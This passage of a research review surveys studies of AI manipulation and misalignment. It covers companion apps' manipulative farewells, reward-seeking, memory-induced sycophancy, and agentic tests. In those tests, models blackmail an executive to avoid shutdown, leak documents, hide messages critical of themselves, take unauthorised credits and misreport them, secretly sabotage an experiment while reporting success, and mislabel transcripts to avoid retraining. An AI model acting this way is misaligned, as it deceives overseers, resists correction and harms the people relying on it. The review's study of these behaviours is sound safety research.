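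Training on heart reactions led Meta's chatbot to end conversations too early, but companies that earn money from the time people spend in an app have an interest in prolonging them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye and recorded the reply.

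They judged 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz to be emotionally manipulative, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. Another 13% described holding the user back.

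To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six scripted replies, and people could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Likely to stop using the app |
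|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer, but by less than a minute and a half on average. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment. Among 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at one more thing worked about equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute chats.

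The hint also kept people in the app longest, and it made them no more likely to want to stop using it than the neutral farewell did. Clinging and threats kept people for less time and made them more likely to want to stop using it. Training on time spent in the app would therefore favour the hint, and users' complaints would do little to correct this.

It is not known whether any company trained its chatbot this way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning. The companies have a commercial interest in longer sessions, but that does not show that training rewarded the models for prolonging them. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, which suggests that they are default behaviour, but a prompt or a trained habit could equally have produced that default.

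Imitation is also a serious possibility. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and on Character.ai users write the characters themselves. A jealous boyfriend in a role-play might grab someone's arm because such characters do so in fiction. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid these tactics, but it differs from the others in purpose and business model, and perhaps also in its model and prompts, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A better test would keep the character's description fixed and compare the same model before and after training on engagement. Removing the description from the same model's prompt would then show how much of the behaviour depends on it.

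### Do models come to seek reward as such?

A model that games its ratings may have learned only habits that the ratings happened to favour. It could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

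Ordinary tests can't detect it when the grader and the developers want the same thing. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other:

1. Take two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which imply that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Train the other on documents that swap these preferences.
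3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may treat such a statement as a sign that it is being tested and do what the testers seem to want.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during capabilities training, without safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to complete the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

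Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on trivial matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. That makes it less likely that the models had simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. In a separate test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before training that taught it to cheat on programming tests, and by 86 points afterwards.

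These results come mainly from coding tasks and don't show a model manipulating a person. But a model that looks for whatever its grader rewards could do the same with a human rater, including one it had not met in training. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that treats approval as an end from one that treats it as a means, for example to avoid modification. Influencing a rater is a means to approval for the first model, while the second may stop trying to please the rater once the rater can no longer affect its goal.

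Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with more training, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many different tasks, whereas a habit such as hiding booking errors helps in only one. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) reach a similar prediction mathematically in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. For a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

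If that is right, variety in training would discourage narrow tricks but encourage a more general one that is harder to detect. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, so a company that tested it only in that condition would have concluded that it was mostly honest.

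## Do memory and personalisation make manipulation more likely?

A chatbot's memory might hold a profile of the user, notes on earlier conversations or a record of which replies received good ratings. Memory can make manipulation more likely in two ways. It makes the system more capable by giving it information for tailoring influence to a particular person. It can also let influence in one session improve results in a later one, which creates an incentive to manipulate only if something is optimising results across sessions.

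### Asking now, using later

Suppose a customer uses the booking assistant twice and rates each visit out of ten. Ordinary service earns a 5 each time. If the assistant asks on the first visit what frightens her about flying, she finds the question intrusive and gives it a 4. If it still has her answer on the second visit, it can use her fear to sell her insurance she doesn't need and get a 7 for seeming attentive. The table compares asking with not asking.

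| | Training maximises each rating separately | Training maximises the total |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Not asking is better (5 to 4) | Not asking is better (10 to 9) |
| Memory | Not asking is better (5 to 4) | Asking is better (11 to 10) |

The assistant has a reason to get her to reveal her fear only if it has a memory and training scores both visits together. But if she mentions the fear unprompted, an assistant with memory could exploit it on the second visit even when training scores each visit separately, because doing so immediately earns a higher rating. The simulated therapist that encouraged harmful urges only in gullible users could also tailor its behaviour to the user, although it used their backgrounds rather than memories of earlier visits.

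Deleting the assistant's notes would not remove every delayed reward, because the customer also remembers past interactions. If the assistant makes her dependent on it in March, it can benefit in April even if it doesn't recognise her. Optimisation can also happen outside training, because the assistant may revise its own notes after every rating.

### Learning from ratings without retraining

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three things that optimisation can change: a model's weights, the choice among several candidate outputs, and lasting text such as instructions, examples or memories. A system with fixed weights can therefore still adapt to its ratings through the text it reads. Pan and colleagues described *in-context reward hacking* in 2024, in which a model exploits flaws in the feedback in its prompt instead of doing the task.

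In an early demonstration, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models tasks on which only cheating could earn a high score. One task required a model to edit a checklist to make the user think it had completed research tasks it had not done. After each failed attempt, the model saw its score, reflected on how to improve and tried again, with the earlier attempts still in its prompt. The small model GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts, but cheated in 2% of runs with reflection. For the other models, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%.

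Each run allowed several attempts, which alone raises the rate, but repetition can hardly explain such a large change. So a deceptive strategy that almost never appears in single-attempt tests can emerge within one conversation. It is much less clear how often this would happen in ordinary use, because these tasks were impossible to complete honestly.

More recent models are still sensitive to misleading feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail them. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced fewer correct programs after repeated feedback than at the start. For most of the models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong tests made sense, which looks more like misplaced trust in the tests than an attempt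 to game them. The experiment had no users for the models to manipulate, but it shows that training affects how much feedback sways a model. Reinforcement learning on coding raised one small model's total number of such errors from 229 to 855. When the training included wrong feedback, the total fell to 85.

An exploit discovered in one conversation may end there unless it is saved in a shared prompt or memory, where it affects later conversations too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge model that gave extra weight to certain keywords. An automatic prompt optimiser exploited this by making the system begin every explanation with a preamble full of them. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. With a human judge, the same process could produce flattery.

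In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing how memory affects the way a system treats people. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. None of the models behaved unsafely without the record, but with it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose, in more than 60% of cases, actions that had earned good ratings but went against the interests of users or others. In one case, a medical assistant offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to someone with a gunshot wound.

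These records can strongly influence a model. In a later version of the test, from *ANCHOR* (2026), a customer service log shows a success rate of 99.5% for refunds and 2.0% for explanations of the company's policy. A model could take this as guidance on what its employer wants, and grant refunds without aiming to influence the customer's rating. Shao and colleagues found some support for this reading. When they told the models to treat memories only as references, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. An unjustified refund also costs the company money without deceiving the customer. False reassurance is closer to manipulation, but the researchers' measure does not separate it from unjustified refunds.

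The researchers also let a Qwen model build up its own memory over 100 simulated service conversations. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly got worse around round 60. Shortly before that, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then connected refunds with high ratings. They tracked only ten test requests, so the timing is a little uncertain, but the case illustrates how one stored rating might change later behaviour without retraining.

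The effect of a record also depends on the model and the setting. In *ANCHOR*'s 41 cases, Qwen3-8B-Base responded safely in 25, including every case in medicine and finance but only one of ten in sales. A version trained on tasks it generated itself responded safely in 14 cases. When a second model supervised that training, the number rose to 30.

### Notes that outlast a conversation

Several studies from 2026 examine whether remembered information keeps affecting an AI system where it should not. They study how users or notes influence the system, not whether the system manipulates users.

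Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, introduce the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark, a set of 1,600 tasks that they ran on sixteen models in two agent frameworks. In each task, a user makes a claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wipe the conversation, keep any notes the agent saved, and ask three neutral questions in a new chat. For example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

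Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% when it had not. But the agents decided what to save, and they may have tended to save claims they would have relied on anyway. Experiments with one model, MiniMax-M3, provide better evidence that the notes themselves matter. A strong instruction not to save claims reduced failures to the level of runs with no saved claim. Editing the stored note reduced failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other.

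Newer models generally did better. GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of runs in one framework and 53% in the other, compared with 15% and 13% for GPT-6 Sol. But a saved note still more than doubled the failure rate of the later generations. The software that manages the notes can matter as much as the model. GLM-5.1, for example, failed in 70% of runs in one framework and 21% in the other.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, so a passing opinion can come to look like a fact. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) likewise reports cases in which remembered details about a user affected a factual conclusion. This could make flattery last longer, since the agent keeps agreeing after the user has stopped pressing the point. But Mao and colleagues did not test whether an agent tries to change what anyone believes.

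Memory can also affect actions unrelated to what it records. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, wrote 105 scenarios that pair a professional task with irrelevant personal memories. In one, a user who skims novels asks for help merging a large product catalogue, and the agent chooses a quick check of the data instead of a comprehensive one. Across eight models, memories suggesting a trait such as impatience or thrift worsened 38% to 83% of the critical tool settings. With neutral memories of similar length, the figure was 5% to 12%.

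These are worst-case figures, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. When they swapped memories between scenarios so that the wording no longer matched the task, the effect shrank by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

The study measures tool settings, not manipulation, but it suggests that if an agent treats people differently once it has a memory, the memory's contents may be spilling over into its behaviour without the agent acting strategically. In Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers found that the memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to be impatient or thrifty.

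In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether drift remains after restoring an agent's original description of itself. The agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini, began with a description that emphasised caution. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent collect memories of users who preferred them, and then restored the original description. A judge model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The average rating was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

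The experiment is small, and it measures a drift in style, not manipulation. It also lacks a condition in which the agent collects the same memories under its original description. The memories recorded that users wanted speed and confidence, so the agent may have been respecting their wishes. Still, an operator who wants to remove a manipulative habit may have to clear the agent's memory as well as correct its prompt.

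### How much does tailoring persuade?

If memory makes a system better at influencing people, personal information should make its arguments more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. They instructed 19 language models to argue for one side of a political issue. They gave some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases also nine details such as age and party. The researchers put this information in the prompt, trained models on personalised conversations, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

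Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to use facts and evidence added another 2.29. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. In a conversation, the model can tailor its arguments to a person's actual objections, which may already provide much of what a stored profile would.

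A small average effect can still include large effects on a few people. If personal information moved 2% of people by an extra 20 points and the rest by none, the average would be 0.4 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found. There is no evidence that this happened, but a system that targeted a vulnerable minority could produce this pattern. The conversations lasted only nine minutes on average, and nine details are far fewer than a companion app could collect in a year.

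The same experiments provide better evidence that influence can last into a later session. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A system that optimised results over several weeks could therefore benefit from changing someone's mind today.

Evidence on longer contact is mainly about attachment and trust. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) summarises the AI Security Institute's studies of nearly 100,000 people. Over time, people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and moderately relationship-seeking systems produced the strongest attachment. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions. Trust and attachment may make people easier to influence, but these findings do not show that memory causes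 either, since people can also grow attached to a system that remembers nothing about them.

### An experiment on memory itself

*STARK* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that compared an assistant with and without memory, used by 40 managers who negotiate with vendors. Each of 200 vendors had three otherwise identical deals: one with memory, one with memory but no sharing between managers, and one without memory. Memory reduced the number of negotiating rounds by 18% and raised the share of deals that met their target by 9 percentage points. The assistant suggested tactics that had worked before, but the trial did not measure whether they were honest.

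In a human study from *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), people were more satisfied with an agent that remembered their preferences than with one that did not. This could mean that the agent with memory was more useful or that it was better at pleasing them. A manipulation score would help distinguish the two.

A decisive experiment would give the same agent the same goal, with and without memory, and score its messages for both manipulation and success. Some agents should receive notes about a different user, to show whether any effect comes from knowing the user or just from having more text in the prompt. Training some agents on the rating for each session and others on the total across sessions would show whether delayed rewards matter.

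The first session would be especially informative because the agent has no notes on the person yet, so any extra manipulation cannot come from knowing more about them. If agents trained on the total rating asked more intrusive questions in that session when they had a memory than when they didn't, the most likely explanation would be that training had rewarded them for collecting information to use later.

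## How do stated goals, goal conflicts and blocked honest routes change what agents do?

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic released in June 2025, describes the best-known experiment on goals and threats. Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave each language model a goal, such as serving American interests, and let it read and send emails at a fictional company. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would shut it down at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

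The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In these runs the model faced both a threat of replacement and a *goal conflict*, meaning the company's new plans clashed with the goal it had given the model.

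A goal conflict or a threat of replacement was enough by itself to produce harmful behaviour. In a test set at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when their goal conflicted with the company's, although nobody threatened to replace them. In another version of the email test, the replacement was a better model with the same goal, and models still used blackmail.

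The version with the better replacement fits poorly with the argument from instrumental convergence, because a better successor would achieve the same goal anyway. Some models wrote that they distrusted the successor, which would again give them an instrumental reason to avoid being replaced. Others wrote that "self-preservation is critical", which treats survival as an end in itself or may simply echo stories about threatened machines.

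Blackmail is open coercion, so it does not count as manipulation under definitions that require covertness. Claude Sonnet 3.6 came closer to manipulation in one run. Without making a threat, it emailed the executive's wife, posing as an automated security system and falsely claiming that company policy required it to report misconduct.

The researchers also asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested. The researchers grouped the runs by Claude's own conclusion rather than assigning the belief at random, so something else about a run could have affected both the conclusion and the blackmail. Still, a gap this large suggests that tests can understate what a model would do if it believed the situation was real.

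Experiments that block honest routes can overstate how often agents would act harmfully in real use. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes the researchers' caveat that they deliberately limited the models' options and forced a choice between failure and harm. An agent in a real company could usually complain to someone else, ask for a delay or propose a compromise.

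### Newer models

Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the original blackmail test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the earlier blackmail mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. When given an inbox and a crisis, the model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in such stories. In one of the tests, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

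Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the results on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the average misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which the AI advised users about their ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well, even though the AI in those chats had no tools and faced no threat.

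A perfect score can partly reflect training on scenarios that resemble the test, which Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 but no later models. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

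Recent models from other developers do less well on newer tests. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines five kinds of threat, including shutdown and the loss of data or tools, with seven industries to make 35 scenarios. In each one, an agent doing routine office work discovers a threat through its tools and comes across an opportunity to misbehave. The scenarios omit the looming deadline used in the email test. Misconduct rates across ten models differed by up to 62 percentage points, with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest and Claude Sonnet 4.6 close to zero.

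### Varying one factor at a time

If blackmail stops when researchers remove the threat from a scenario, the threat may still not have been the cause. Suppose they started with a scenario that contained a threat, saw no misconduct, and adjusted the wording until some appeared. Removing the threat would then probably reduce misconduct even if threats don't affect the model's behaviour, because the researchers selected wording that produced misconduct with the threat present, and almost any change would move the scenario away from that version.

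Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tried to avoid this problem in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 test environments in which a model could take *unsanctioned* action, meaning action that violates norms or people's intentions. The first versions typically produced no such action, so they too had to adjust the environments. But they checked each adjustment on randomly chosen models and random combinations of conditions, which makes comparisons between the conditions fairer. They then collected 628,653 samples from 23 models while varying 12 factors independently.

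Six of the factors are *strategic*. They change how useful unsanctioned action would be to a system pursuing a goal, or how likely people are to notice that action. The other six are for comparison.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid actions people would not want |
| Whether people's aims conflict with that goal | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
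| Whether an AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review the model's actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the action would achieve its effect | Date of the scenario |
| Whether the model's written reasoning is private | Name of the tags around that reasoning |

The researchers estimated the effect of each factor with a *logistic regression*, which gives the probability of unsanctioned action as

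P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

Here b is a baseline for a given model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor's current setting. The contributions add up inside the exponential, so changing one factor multiplies the odds of unsanctioned action by a fixed number, called the *odds ratio*.

The same odds ratio can change a rate by very different numbers of percentage points, depending on the starting rate. At a rate of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. An odds ratio of 1.5 makes them 1.5 to 19, which is a rate of 1.5/20.5, or 7.3%. Two such factors together would raise the rate to 10.6%. A single factor with the same ratio raises a rate of 50% to 60%, and one of 90% to 93%.

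AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the research, reports that a stated goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned action by roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. These were the most influential strategic factors. When either had a significant effect on a model in an environment, it increased unsanctioned action 92% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one scenario. The effects of threats, and of claims that the model's reasoning was private, were less consistent. The most influential non-strategic factors were instructions to avoid unwanted actions and instructions about whether to act independently or consult people.

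Whether the action would work made little difference to the models' behaviour. This is hard to explain instrumentally, because a system that hides a message to prevent a decision has no reason to hide it if the decision-maker will hear the news anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models responded more to the drama of the situation than to consequences. They add that the models may not have noticed that the action was pointless, because the clues about effectiveness were often subtle, while a goal conflict might take up several paragraphs.

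To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's predictions by itself and when added to the other group, then averaged the two improvements. For example, if the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 points alone, the non-strategic factors by 50, and all 12 together by 100, then adding the strategic factors to the non-strategic ones gains 50 points. The strategic factors' average improvement is therefore 55 points, which gives them a 55% share of the total. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the strategic factors' share was between 30% and 70%, with an average slightly above half.

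The roughly equal split depends on which factors the researchers chose, and a longer list of strategic factors or more forceful wording could have changed it. The split is still evidence against both the idea that the models only follow instructions and the idea that they only pursue goals.

The share did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable, but sensitivity to goal conflict tended to increase. It was particularly high in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Much of their sensitivity came from one environment, in which a manager asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one they often asked the manager to confirm first, which counted as unsanctioned because time was short.

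Asking for confirmation is not really sabotage. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded this environment and three others with ambiguous outcomes, the effects of stated goals and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models but barely changed in the less capable half. So the evidence that newer models are more sensitive to goal conflict is weak, and part of the effect may come from models acting cautiously.

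A stated goal is also an instruction. One version told the assistant to put practical outcomes ahead of abstract principles and to be wary of anything that could harm the company. In a long passage of reasoning about the chip email, Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly considered whether those lines overrode the manager's request. A model in that position may be pursuing the goal or trying to obey two conflicting instructions, and the regression cannot distinguish between them.

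### A message that the chief executive never sees

Three of the environments come close to manipulation. In them, an assistant decides which workplace messages the chief executive should see. One message recommends ending the use of the AI, cancelling improvements to it or abandoning plans to use it more widely. If the assistant hides that message, the executive does not learn of a reason to restrict the AI and has no way of knowing that the message was hidden.

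On average, the models hid the message in 6% of samples when it recommended ending the AI's use, and in 5% of samples in each of the other two environments. Rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the recommendation to end its use in 25% of samples and Claude Opus 4.1 in 22%, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never did.

Some of this behaviour may result from confusion. In one transcript, an employee warns the executive that the assistant is biasing his priorities and asks him to cancel its wider use. Claude Opus 4 notes that the message is about itself, then dismisses it on the grounds that direct messages reach the executive anyway, even though it has been told that he will not see dismissed messages unless he searches for them. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar justifications fairly often, and could not tell whether the model had misunderstood, had given a false reason for its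 choice, or was trying to mislead anyone who read its reasoning.

Most of the other outcomes look less like manipulation. In the environment with the highest rate (51%), models recommended releasing an AI system even though records showed it had cheated on tests. Many of these models had not read all the records.

### When the honest route is closed

Instrumental convergence alone does not explain why a system would choose dishonest means over honest ones. A blocked honest route supplies a reason.

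Suppose an agent gains 10 points for finishing a task and loses 3 for breaking a rule, and a forbidden shortcut always works. If the permitted route works 96% of the time, taking the shortcut adds only 0.4 points on average, less than the 3 lost by breaking the rule. If the permitted route is blocked, the shortcut adds all 10 points, which outweighs the loss. Tripling the value of the task while the permitted route is open has a much smaller effect than blocking that route, because it raises the shortcut's advantage only to 1.2 points.

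In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested agents in conditions much like these. They built seven tasks for agents working at a command line. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run out. The agent can reduce the service's costs and request more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

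The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Of these, 57 came from Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 73 came from three of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table compares the different versions.

| Change | Compared with | Effect on use of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted route blocked | Ordinary version | +15.7 points |
| Shortcut permitted | Ordinary version | +6.2 points |
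| Policy on the shortcut vague | Ordinary version | +4.8 points |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 points |
| Task described as critical | Ordinary version | No comparable increase |
| Existential framing added | Task described as critical | No comparable increase |

With 210 runs of each version, blocking the permitted route added 33 cases. The agents usually tried that route first and took the shortcut only after it failed. Most, however, stopped when the permitted route failed, and only 12% of the blocked tasks were completed. In one blocked task that left the service 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

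Agents used the shortcut less when it was useless, which supports an instrumental explanation better than the raw count does. But the policy permitted the shortcut in both versions compared, so the result shows that agents favour shortcuts that help, not whether usefulness also makes them more likely to break rules. The high-stakes result is limited too, because the permitted route succeeded in 95.7% of runs when it was open, and a more important task therefore gave the agents little extra reason to cheat. The researchers did not combine high stakes with a blocked route, where the arithmetic above suggests that stakes would matter more.

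An agent can break a rule without being manipulative. GLM-5.1 took money without permission but did not try to mislead anyone, since it recorded the transfer in logs that the finance department could see. Manipulative-looking behaviour appeared mostly in the agents' final reports. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had avoided bypassing a cost control when it had modified one.

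### From blocked routes to people

In two scenarios described by Lynch and colleagues, a human decision blocks the agent. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind and objects to an experiment that would alter a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead rejects its objections and restricts its right to post them. Gemini reasons that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would notice and restart it. It then plants a file that makes the experiment do nothing, and reports that the run succeeded.

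Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Of the other 11 models tested, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. Many of them interfered openly, for example by putting the job on hold and telling the team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 11 of 20 runs. Open interference still overrides people's decisions, but they can respond to it.

The other scenario comes closest to manipulating a person. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, assists a fictional team at Anthropic and discovers that the company is about to overstate a new model's resistance to misuse. It raises the problem with the team and then the company's leadership, who tell it they are satisfied. After the release, it tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. It also cannot post in a channel shared with other companies.

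Atlas then turns to Jenny, a hesitant junior researcher. It sends her the evidence and tells her that the files may soon disappear and that outsiders are praising the misleading result. It promises to support her if she acts, and points out that a question from her would fit naturally into the discussion. It also warns her about the risk to her career, which it says it will not ask her to sacrifice. Jenny eventually asks for help with a post that will look like an ordinary question about methods, and Atlas drafts it.

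Whether Atlas manipulated Jenny is debatable. It gave her real evidence and was open about what it hoped would happen, but it kept returning to the subject and made a risky act seem easy. It most clearly concealed something from the readers of the post, who did not know the post's purpose. The same model scored 0% on the blackmail test, but Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to score such coaching automatically, so there is no figure for how often it happens.

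The scenario gave Atlas no explicit goal of exposing the company, although its instructions told it to do the right thing even when that was hard. A goal conflict can therefore come from values a model learned in training, without anyone assigning it a goal.

Lynch and colleagues tested this more cleanly by asking models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". In the main version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train the behaviour away, and Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt instead said that developers would train against behaviour labelled "compliant", its error rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

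The transcripts and the correct answers were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. The models gave false labels, which mislead the people who rely on them, more often when doing so would protect behaviour the models treated as right. This is unusually good evidence of deception as a means to an end. Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the researchers chose transcripts about issues that matter particularly to Claude models.

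Here too, giving the models an honest option reduced the behaviour. When the researchers let them decline to label a transcript, the rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 4.4% for Mythos Preview, from 74.4% to 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and from 82.2% to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. The models still gave some false labels even though declining carried no penalty, perhaps because declining would have been less effective at protecting the behaviour the transcript showed.

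### How far instructions help

In the original email test, the researchers told models not to endanger people and not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage. VentureBeat reports that with these instructions, blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37%. That is a large reduction, but in more than a third of runs the model still disregarded an instruction that forbade almost exactly what it did.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried three remedies on the two Gemini models and the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. Without them, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the permitted route was blocked. Each remedy reduced this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles, a statement of the specific rule in the prompt, and a tool for reporting the blocked route, where using it counted as completing the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more than Gemini 3 Flash, which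 still took the shortcut in three or four of nine runs under each remedy.

The samples are too small to rank the remedies, but the remedies work differently. A reminder makes the rule harder to overlook, while the reporting tool also changes the incentive, because an honest report now counts as success. This addresses the cause if an agent breaks rules because failure is unacceptable.

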